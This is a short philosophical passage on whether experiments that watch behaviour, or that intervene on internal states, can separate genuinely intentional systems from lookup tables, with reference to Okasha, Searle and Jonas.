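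Okasha thinks that no experiment could distinguish genuinely intentional behaviour from behaviour that looks intentional in every respect. He is right if experimenters can only watch what a system does. If they can also change its internal states, they can distinguish a lookup table from a program that evaluates its options. Even then, Searle would deny that the number the program computes means anything to the program, and Jonas would ask what the program stands to lose.
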